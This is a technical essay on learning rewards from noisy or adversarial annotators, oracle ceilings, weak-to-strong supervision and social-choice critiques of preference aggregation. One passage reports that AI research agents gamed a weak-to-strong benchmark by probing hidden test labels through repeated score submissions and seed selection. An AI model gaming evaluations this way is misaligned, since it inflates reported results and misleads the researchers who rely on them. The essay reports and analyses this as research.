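Someone who always picks the worse clip is as informative as someone who always picks the better one, provided we know which is which. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build a method on this, TriTrust-PBRL. It learns a reward model R and a signed trust α for each annotator:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−αₖ × (R(A) − R(B)))).

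The trust α replaces β in B-Pref's formula, except that the method has to learn α, which can be negative. During training, α rises for annotators whose answers agree with the current reward model, falls for those who contradict it, and drifts towards zero for those who answer at random. A negative α reverses an annotator's answers, which makes them useful.

The annotators don't need to label the same pairs, because their labels all train one reward model. Crowd-PrefRL, by contrast, needs all 15 users to label every comparison. With the same effort, they could label 15 different comparisons.

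Reversing the sign of R and of every α leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a model that has everything backwards, treating honest annotators as liars, fits the answers equally well. Rodrigues and Pereira faced a similar ambiguity with the crowd layer and initialized every annotator's matrix to the identity. Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero for every clip and equal trust in all annotators. The first update is then effectively an equal vote, and the larger side sets the direction of the reward. After that, the trust values separate and reinforce this direction.

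The first test of this used 500 artificial trajectories with a known reward instead of a robot. Each annotator labelled 256 pairs. A run counted as correct if the learned reward correlated with the true reward above 0.5. The table gives the share of correct runs out of 200, including runs that started from large random rewards.

| Annotators | Start from zero reward | Start from large random rewards |
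|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 answering at random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

The zeros-first version always follows the majority, even when the majority is wrong. The results in the other column are harder to explain. Hosseini and colleagues argue that large random rewards point in an arbitrary direction before the labels have any effect, but that alone would suggest a rate of around 50% for every crowd. Starting values as small as those of an ordinary network caused few problems.

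With ten annotators and every possible mix of the three types, the zero start found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones (the reliable-majority condition). It did no better than chance when the two groups were equal, and failed when there were more adversarial annotators. Annotators who answer at random have little effect, although many of them can make the outcome less certain when the other two groups are nearly equal in size.

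Comparing the learned reward with an oracle baseline would reveal that it is backwards, and so would a few true labels, but more labels from the same annotators would not. If the learned reward ranks either 90% or 10% of pairs correctly, checking five pairs against the true labels and going with the majority identifies which case holds 99% of the time.

In the robot experiments, four simulated annotators, three of them reliable, each labelled different pairs. The ceiling was a policy trained on the true reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The baseline was PEBBLE, the preference-learning method that TriTrust extends, which weights all annotators equally. With an adversarial fourth annotator on Sweep-Into, a robot arm task, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, SAC 100%, and PEBBLE near zero, so TriTrust recovered roughly 85% of the gap between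 PEBBLE and SAC. On Cheetah-Run, TriTrust reached a return of about 800, matching SAC from the middle of training onwards, while RIME, the next best preference-learning method, reached at most 570. RIME detects individual comparisons that seem wrong but cannot identify a consistently adversarial annotator, so this test suits TriTrust particularly well. The methods performed more similarly when the fourth annotator answered at random.

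An adversary can be more useful than an annotator who answers at random. In a test on Walker-Walk with 500 comparisons and five annotators, two were reliable and two were random. The return was 533 when the fifth was adversarial and 263 when the fifth was also random. Hosseini and colleagues also tried replacing signed trust with a Dawid–Skene model, which learns the probability that each annotator reports the true preference. This model can also represent reliable, random and adversarial annotators, but its return levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for TriTrust, and later dropped to about 700.

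An annotator whose labels seem reversed may have different preferences. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 users watching a hopping robot. Eleven preferred clips in which it moved forward faster, and four preferred clips in which it jumped higher. After 25,000 steps of training, the spectral weights separated the two groups, but after 100,000 steps they no longer did. By then, the clips with more forward speed also tended to have higher jumps, so the groups gave the same answers. Early in training, a method that discounts or reverses dissenters would have treated the four as unreliable, though they reported their own preferences correctly.

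### What the distance contains

The control papers don't all use the same ceiling:

| Work | Same method with an error-free annotator | Policy trained on the true reward | Distance to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Often large when answers are wrong, shown in plots |
| Chhan and colleagues | Yes | No | Small on two of three tasks, shown in plots |
| Hosseini and colleagues | No | Yes | About 15 points on Sweep-Into, roughly none on Cheetah-Run |

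B-Pref's main measure divides a method's return by the return of a policy trained on the true reward. This equals the gap recovered when the lower reference is zero, so a method gets credit even for the return a robot would have achieved with the crudest handling of the labels.

Part of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward comes from learning from comparisons, even error-free ones. B-Pref's walking tasks used at most 2,000 comparisons, which contain at most 2,000 bits of information, while training on the true reward can use millions of steps. If PEBBLE reached 90% on Sweep-Into with error-free annotators, 10 of the 15 points between TriTrust and SAC would come from using comparisons, and TriTrust would have achieved about 94% of what was possible with better labels, rather than 85%.

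Hosseini and colleagues did not report that run for Sweep-Into. Their closest experiment used a crowd of five reliable annotators on Walker-Walk, and its results largely stopped improving after 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons. But these annotators have a rationality of 1, which in B-Pref's model still allows mistakes on close pairs. The missing run matters less on Cheetah-Run, because TriTrust already matches the policy trained on the true reward, leaving almost no gap to explain.

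When the ceiling is a run with an error-free annotator, the gap between it and a noisy run excludes the performance lost by learning from comparisons instead of the true reward. The two runs still label different clips, because the robot learns while the comparisons are coming in, so earlier labels affect its later behavior. The runs also compare different pairs, because the algorithm asks about pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. Even the error rate of a simulated crowd can change from run to run, since simulated annotators with a finite β make more mistakes when the clips are more alike.

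The choice of questions strongly affects returns. Lee and colleagues kept the annotator fixed on Quadruped and changed only how the algorithm selected pairs. Selecting uncertain pairs gave higher returns than selecting at random, even though the annotator called more of those pairs a tie. Two runs with different questions can therefore have very different returns for reasons other than the accuracy of the answers.

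PEBBLE's collapse on Sweep-Into may be an example. With three reliable annotators and one adversary, most answers about clearly different clips are still right, so a reward model with plenty of comparisons should rank clips in roughly the right order even if it weights all annotators equally. The near-total failure suggests that early errors led the robot into behaviour that later training couldn't correct. Hosseini and colleagues similarly attribute TriTrust's success there to correcting the reward before the policy drifts too far.

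Researchers could separate the two effects by saving the comparisons from both runs and labelling each set twice, once with the crowd and once with the truth. Training on the same comparisons with each set of labels would measure the harm from label errors. To measure the effect of which comparisons were chosen, they could train on each set of comparisons with labels from the same source. Chhan and colleagues did part of this when they computed their crowds' error rates on comparisons from an oracle run, but they didn't train robots on the relabelled comparisons. A developer who only wants to know how much perfect annotators would improve the final robot can use the ordinary gap, since in practice the labels and the comparisons would change together.

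*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri et al., 2026) takes most of its labels from a model that compares video frames with a description of the task, and asks an oracle only about uncertain pairs. The paper reports matching the performance of PEBBLE trained entirely on oracle labels while using 50% to 80% fewer of them. It treats the oracle as a source of labels to use sparingly, so it measures how many oracle labels are saved at equal performance instead of how much performance is lost to bad labels.

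In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), the agent receives both the true reward and feedback from simulated trainers of varying quality, who tell it whether individual actions were right or wrong. The method estimates each trainer's reliability as the feedback comes in. Because the agent already has the true reward, a policy trained on that reward alone is the natural lower reference rather than a ceiling, and the crowd's feedback mainly speeds up learning.

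### Reliability in language-model training

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 for training language models estimate which annotators, or which preferences, to trust. Hosseini and colleagues summarise three. Reliability-aware preference learning (RAPL) estimates how reliable each judgement is and weights the training of the reward model accordingly. RE-PO estimates both the reliability of each annotator and the probability that each label is correct, and uses both to weight updates to the language model. RGPO infers a consensus from inconsistent human feedback and makes larger updates where reliable annotators agree.

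RE-PO uses a form of expectation–maximisation, as in the work of Raykar and colleagues. In the simplest version, suppose an annotator is right 70% of the time. If the current model gives the annotator's chosen answer a 90% probability of being better, the label is 95% likely to be correct. If the model gives it only 20%, the label is 37% likely to be correct and would have much less influence on training. The model may therefore discount annotators who are right about something it hasn't learned yet. Comparing it with a model trained on true labels would help to show how often this happens.

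Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, look at chatbot users who choose between two answers to their own question. Some read both answers, while others click at random. Every user asks different questions, so nobody can check one user's choices against another's. Cai and Li's solution is to generate the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer a share μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η (from 0 to 1) picks it with probability

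1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with attentiveness η = 0.2 picks it about 55% of the time. Over 50 choices, chance moves such a share by about 7 points, so the two types are usually distinguishable. But we can estimate only the product η × (μ − 1/2) from these choices. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or barely attentive with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons labelled by experts. Similarly, the crowd's answers in TriTrust don't determine the direction of the reward, but a small number of trusted labels does.

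The experiment used 400 simulated users with 50 choices each, and a large reward model in place of an attentive user's judgement. A language model was then trained on the choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original model.

| Models that wrote the two answers | μ | All users | Top users by estimated attentiveness | Top users by true attentiveness | Gap recovered |
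|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% | 57% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 0% |

The method fails in the last row, as it should. When the same model writes both answers, attentive and careless users pick each side equally often, so their choices can't be used to tell them apart.

The column Cai and Li call "DPO+Oracle" resembles a known-reliability aggregator, not an oracle baseline, because it selects users by their true attentiveness and then trains on whatever they answered. In this simulation the average attentiveness is 0.75 and a careless answer is right half the time, so about one label in eight is wrong. Removing the least attentive fifth of users, as the filter in their main experiments does, would lower that only to about one in ten and would discard a fifth of the data. The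 three-point gap between 64% and 67% in the first two rows therefore measures the loss from having to guess who is attentive, and the remaining wrong labels may be causing a larger loss.

Cai and Li compared finished models at several cutoffs and found that keeping 80% of users also worked best for this mix of users. A developer without a trusted score for those models couldn't tune the filter this way.

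A model trained on clean labels would show how large the remaining loss is. In this set-up, the reward model can already label the better answer in each of the 20,000 comparisons, so this would take only one more training run on those labels, with no users filtered out.

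## The ceiling when a weaker model stands in for the human

The simulated annotators in the control experiments make mistakes according to a formula a researcher wrote. Burns and colleagues instead used a small language model that had learned the task imperfectly, so nobody designed its mistakes. They wanted to study a future problem in which people have to train models whose work they can't fully judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. As a present-day substitute, they had the small model label data for a much larger one.

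### A small model labels, a large one learns

Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half. A small model, the weak supervisor, trains on the true labels of the first half and then labels the second half with a probability for each answer. A large model, the student, trains on those probabilities. Another copy of the large model trains on true labels, and its score is the ceiling. All the models belong to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

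The student may do better than its supervisor because a large model probably learned most of what it needs to answer a science question during pretraining, so the labels only have to show it which task to perform. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling intuitively as everything the strong model knows about the task.

They tested this on three families of tasks. The results date from 2023 and from models that are now several generations old.

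| Task | True label | Gap recovered with plain training | With the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Answer key | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Best first move | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Higher, especially for large students (shown in plots) |
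| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | The answer a human labeller preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | About 10 to 20 points more |

The method that worked on the language tasks adds a confidence loss, which lets the student disagree with its supervisor. It replaces each training label with a mixture:

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

The weight α on the student's own prediction starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student is confident that it is correct, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training reinforces the student's prediction. This relies on the student being right, and with smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried several methods in the same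 three-model design and found possible signs of consistent improvement only with a version of this loss.

The chess experiments used a chain of models. The smallest model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labels new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the student. This helped because training a student directly on a weaker model's labels worked well on chess only when the two models were close in size. The chain helped little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

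### When the true label is a labeller's choice

In the reward modelling task, the true labels are human preferences, so the ceiling is a model that has learned to predict labellers' preferences. The gap recovered measures how close the student comes to predicting those preferences as well as the ceiling model does.

If labellers get a share ε of the test labels wrong at random, a model with a real accuracy of a scores ε + (1 − 2ε) × a. Every difference between two models shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, which cancels out when we divide one difference by another. Random labelling errors therefore don't shift the ratio systematically, but they do make it noisier because the differences are smaller.

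A preference that the labellers share doesn't average out. Suppose they favour long answers even when a short one is better. The ceiling model learns this preference from their choices and scores higher on the test because of it. A student that judged the answers on their merits would lose points and appear to have recovered less of the gap.

This may also help explain why the student recovered so little. If part of the task is to learn the labellers' particular habits, pretraining won't have taught them, and a weak model passes them on poorly. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question. The method that helped was the extra round of training without labels, on the conversations and candidate answers alone. Together with the "cheating" stopping rule based on true labels, it raised the share of the gap recovered to between 30%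 and 40%.

Later results show that the share of the gap recovered on preference data varies and can be well above 10%. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on labels from a 1-billion-parameter model. With plain training, the larger models recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap on six public preference datasets when tested on data similar to their training data. Two of the six results were above 100%, which suggests that the ceiling was not a true upper bound on those datasets.

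### One supervisor compared with a crowd

If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. A single weak model that is right 70% of the time gives the same label each time we ask the same question, so taking the majority of five answers leaves its accuracy at 70%. Methods that weight annotators by their agreement with one another can't help here, because there is only one annotator.

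Even with a single annotator, training can average out random errors across items. Burns and colleagues compared random and systematic errors using simple classifiers on science questions. The supervisor saw only some of the student's features, so the student could copy it perfectly, mistakes included, and barely improved on it. When they instead trained the student on equally accurate labels, made by flipping true labels at random, it became far more accurate than those labels.

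A third version added random flips to the labels of the supervisor that the student could copy. The student removed these random errors but kept the supervisor's systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

In a test on the language tasks, they made copying even easier by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"). The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. Apparently, a student that can easily predict its supervisor's answers learns to predict them instead of learning the task.

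In the main experiments, the students copied less than this. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned some of the mistakes, but larger students repeated fewer than smaller ones.

Using several weak supervisors can restore some of the advantage of a crowd. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) trained a student on labels from one, three or five weak models, and the ceiling was 89.8%. The figures below come from the lower-scoring of its two training set-ups.

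| Supervisors | Student's accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One | 77.5% | 42% |
| Three, combined naively | 81.6% | 59% |
| Five, combined naively | 83.2% | 64% |
| Five, combined with a Bayesian method | 83.1% | 63% |

With several supervisors, the paper computes the ratio against each one and averages the results, so the lower reference varies between rows. But the ratios imply that the average supervisor was right roughly 69% to 71% of the time in every case, so better supervisors explain little of the gain. The number of supervisors mattered more here than the rule for combining them. The rule did matter in the other set-up, where the Bayesian method recovered 83% with five supervisors and the naive combination recovered 75%.

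### How far the analogy goes

Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why their results may overstate how well people can supervise stronger systems. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think, since they learn from human writing. The student models in their experiments had no comparable training on the mistakes of small language models. The test that included the supervisor's opinion in the question suggests how much this could matter.

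The other reason is that pretraining data already contain human-level answers to many of the tasks, for example in forum posts. A large model may only have to recall them. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, so those may be harder to draw out of a model.

They partly answer this second worry with an experiment on images. The students were vision models that had learned from images without class labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. Both beat their supervisor on a task whose answers they had never seen. But this is a single experiment, and classifying ordinary photographs is well within human ability.

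The first worry has no such reply, but Burns and colleagues suggest checking it by having third graders label data for a strong model, which would replace the small model's errors with human ones.

Training the ceiling model requires true labels, which won't exist for work that humans can't evaluate. Researchers can therefore measure the gap recovered only on tasks that people can already check, and have to hope that a method that works on those tasks also works on tasks they can't check.

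### Trouble with the ratio

The image experiment also shows how the ratio can mislead. The stronger student was 3.5 points more accurate but recovered 42% of its gap, while the weaker one recovered 58%. A developer would want the stronger student, but a ranking by gap recovered would put it second.

In the crowd experiments, both reference models were the same size and differed only in their labels. When a weaker model supplies the labels, the lower reference is a smaller model, so the student may beat it without learning anything from the labels. On chess, the large model sometimes played better with no puzzle training than after training on a much weaker model's labels. In those cases the labels made it worse, and comparing it only with its supervisor can't show this. A copy of the student without this training would be a useful third reference point.

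The gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is sometimes too small for the ratio to be useful. In four of the six datasets that *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* used with Qwen models, the gap was less than one point. On one of them, a safety dataset, it was about 0.08 of a point, so a student that beat its supervisor by 2.2 points recovered about 2,700% of the gap. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) found that, in one pairing, weak models beat the ceiling on two of its four tasks. It calls the ratio invalid in such cases and leaves those table cells blank.

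The same paper's ceiling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was at most 12.6%. A student that recovered the whole gap between its weak supervisor and that ceiling would still fail about seven problems in eight. The ceiling depends on how well one training recipe works with true labels, and a model trained with a better recipe could score far above it.

A student that recovers most of the gap on one dataset may have learned that dataset's quirks. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a Llama student trained on the UltraFeedback dataset recovered 73% of the gap there, but beat its weak supervisor by only 0.6 of a point on comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. ANCHOR, which penalises the student if its internal representations drift too far from those of the pretrained model, raised that margin to 4.4 points. However, one Qwen student trained with ANCHOR was 2.6 points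 worse than its supervisor on the same helpfulness data.

To fix this, the paper reports the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor on both the original dataset and new ones, and subtracts any loss on the original. This avoids the division, but without the ceiling we can't tell how much more the student could improve.

### Agents that search for a higher ratio

Because the score can be calculated automatically, AI agents can work on raising it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this job to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered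 97% in five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

That 97% is probably higher than the method would achieve on fresh data. The agents couldn't see the true labels directly, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their score on the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test set a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the best result. Others worked out an item's true label by changing their prediction for it and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up, but choosing among honest methods by their test scores also inflates the winner's score.

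The ceiling may also have been too low. One of the agents' best methods, which recovered 93%, averages the predictions of 16 trained models. If the ceiling was a single model, some of that recovery came from averaging, which would have raised the ceiling too.

Tests on new tasks are more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, about twice the human-tuned result. The second recovered 75% in mathematics but reduced performance in coding, where the student's guesses before training, which the method relies on, were much worse. So a good part of the gain carried over to new tasks, though the tests used the same two models.

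The gains did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4. With Anthropic's production training system, one method improved a chat preference score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues, the method tested was a different one, which had recovered 78% of the performance gap in the original experiment. The best method apparently remains untested at that scale.

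The method Wen and colleagues tried combines the supervisor's label with the large model's prediction, much as Raykar and colleagues combined radiologists' labels with a classifier's prediction, except that it lets the estimated error rates vary from item to item. With one supervisor, the large model's prediction is the only evidence against a label, and on the production data it was too weak to correct many errors. Wen and colleagues had asked the model only for a single letter, A or B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would give a stronger signal.

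## The case that preferences have no hidden true label

An oracle baseline needs a fact that annotators report with error. A biopsy provides one, and so does the reward function of a simulated robot. The standard account of learning from human feedback treats comparisons of chatbot answers the same way. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it, every answer has a reward that nobody observes, and annotators' choices are noisy evidence about that reward. This suits the paper's running example, where an annotator could make a factual mistake. Two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One answers Jacob Zuma, the other answers Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator correctly prefers the second.

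The standard account suits other comparisons less well. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other 53, and annotators disagreed about which was better. Critics of the standard account say there is no fact about which answer is better. If a researcher declares one answer correct, hides that label and trains an oracle baseline on it, a method's distance from the ceiling measures how well it guesses the researcher's decision.

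Critics give three arguments that preferences have no hidden true label. Some say annotators often have no preference to report, others say people have real preferences that differ, and others say combining different preferences requires a value judgement that the data can't supply. Any of these could be true without the others, and they call for different remedies.

### Answers with no preference behind them

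In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in the usual practice: that each annotator has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They dispute the first two and mostly leave the third to researchers who study differences in values.

They cite decades of survey research against the first assumption. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Converse found that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many seemed to have no opinion, and people without one may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

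In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One annotator saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave no basis for a stable preference. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time.

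All 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they show that non-attitudes occur but not how common they are. Random scores for a greeting do little damage, because there is little to learn from a greeting. Constructed preferences are more troubling because they tend to arise on the value-laden questions where developers most want human judgement.

Changing the wording of a question can change the answer, which is evidence against the second assumption. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent. About one in six of the repeated judgements differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The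 two requests are similarly dangerous, but the second sounds more like engineering, and people could disagree about whether they are equivalent.

Annotators may also understand the question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could give the same answers every time, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal this difference.

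Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and that removing the least consistent ones flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This bears on the third assumption, because if inconsistency were only random noise, it should not push the average in one direction. Part of the link may come from the scale, though, since an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They also say it is an open question whether removing the least consistent annotators would improve a reward model.

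Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. On four of the trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them why they chose it. They did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One person chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to be linked with Venus but, when shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

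The experiment is weaker evidence against the labels than it seems. Participants had already chosen before the swap, and because the page showed only one answer, they had to remember the other. Some of their justifications still fitted the answer they had originally picked. The experiment shows that people easily lose track of their choices and reasons, but a choice can be sound even if the person soon forgets it.

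Wu also argues that constructed preferences produce structured errors, which averaging doesn't remove. To show the harm, he reversed 30% of the labels in a training set, choosing them in two different ways. The smaller of his two reward models ranked about 23% of the test pairs differently when he reversed the pairs with the clearest winners, and about 40% when he reversed the closest pairs. The second result is a worst case, because Wu reversed every one of the close pairs, whereas annotators who choose at random would get about half of them wrong.

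Some preferences also seem to be more stable than others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own past questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They picked the same answer 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 59% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The 59% figure comes from 29 comparisons and is compatible with guessing.

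A defender of the standard account can accept all this and treat the preference as a probability. Someone who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right reading, but object that the same 75% could come from the order in which the answers appeared, which a model shouldn't learn. They also accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, reflect stable preferences.

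### Stable preferences that differ

When two annotators disagree, and each would give the same answer again next week, it is hard to call either answer noise. Zhang and colleagues studied MultiPref (10,000 comparisons, with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 comparisons, with three to five annotators each), two datasets that kept every annotator's judgement. Annotators favoured different answers in 39% of the MultiPref comparisons and 24% of the HelpSteer2 comparisons, even after Zhang and colleagues left out those with only ties and slight preferences.

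They then read samples of the divided comparisons and noted the likely causes. The table leaves out disagreements about refusals, and its columns add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
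| Taste, as in poems and stories | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or an unclear prompt played a part in more than 75% of the disagreements. They inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the annotators, and the researchers who labelled the causes agreed with each other only moderately. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but it is plausible that taste and unclear prompts contribute to most disagreements. For example, people who want a short answer and people who want a thorough one will disagree about the same pair of responses however carefully they read.

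Taking the majority's choice as the true label hides disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and we ask three of them at random. The majority of the three will prefer B 35% of the time, so the "true" label often depends on which people we asked. An oracle baseline trained on such labels treats them all as correct.

Ordinary reward models don't learn which pairs of answers divide people. Zhang and colleagues trained one in the usual way, on HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scores averaged over annotators. It scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 apart when they were divided and 0.86 apart when most called it a tie. It thus still scored one answer well above the other when annotators were divided. Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem. On MultiPref, the score differences from a Bradley–Terry model trained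 that way were slightly worse than chance at distinguishing strongly divided pairs from agreed ones.

A model that predicts a mean and a spread for each answer's score was better at finding strongly divided pairs, with an AUC of 0.615 compared with 0.458 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. The two models predicted individual choices about equally well (66.4% and 66.3% accuracy). Comparing them only on accuracy, or on how far their accuracy is from a ceiling, would miss this difference.

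### Pooled training as a voting rule

Suppose we could measure how strongly each of 100 annotators prefers answer A or answer B. Sixty prefer A by 1 point each, and forty prefer B by 3 points each. A wins a majority vote by 60 to 40, but B has the higher total utility, the sum of everyone's points, by 120 to 60. Nobody has made a mistake, so better annotators wouldn't settle which answer is better.

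A researcher could use the same comparisons to train two oracle baselines, one on the majority's winners and one on the utility winners. If the two rules disagree about one pair in five and each model learns its labels perfectly, each scores 100% on its own test labels and 80% on the other's. An aggregation method that reproduces the majority's choices would match the first ceiling and fall 20 points short of the second. Under the majority rule, there would be nothing to recover, because a majority vote of the same annotators is correct by definition.

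Adding up the points assumes that a point means the same to everyone, which many people would dispute. Majority vote isn't neutral either, because it counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. This information matters a great deal to the low-income minority. Training on everyone's comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less.

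The user's income is an example of what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. They prove that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule, given unlimited data and a model that can give each option any score. An option's Borda count is its average win rate against the other options.

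With only two options, this gives the same winner as majority vote, but adding a third can change that. An example is an answer C that all 100 annotators consider worse than B, but that the forty still prefer to A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If annotators see each pair equally often, B's fitted Bradley–Terry score is about 0.3 higher than A's. The model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

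Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), this switches the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the example, this step, which looks like routine cleanup of noisy labels, would change the winner back to A.

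The choice of candidate answers also affects the scores. Adding several paraphrases of C would raise B's average further, because B beats them all unanimously. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, so the learned scores can depend on which answers happened to be sampled.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting. If the sixty who like A falsely said that C was better than B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win. A method that estimates reliability from agreement would probably rate these annotators as reliable.

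Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always find the option with the highest average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Even if people with weaker preferences waver more often, two populations can split their votes the same way while differing in which answer has the higher total utility. If the annotators in the two-answer example followed the Bradley–Terry model, those with mild preferences would often pick the answer they liked less, and A would get only about 46% of the votes. A would also get about 46% if 30 people preferred A by 10 points and 70 preferred B by about 1.2 points, but in that population A has the higher total. Halpern and colleagues show that this ambiguity is general unless the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility.

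Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that collecting two comparisons from each annotator, instead of one, can reveal the mix of preferences in the population under fairly mild conditions. A developer could then openly choose a rule for combining these preferences, such as maximizing total utility or giving more weight to those who are worst off.

Pooling does no harm when people's departures from the average utility are random and follow the same distribution for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in this case, under a further mild condition, Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by average utility. Departures caused by ordinary noise fit this description, as do those of most simulated annotators, since the methods tested on them usually assume one shared reward.

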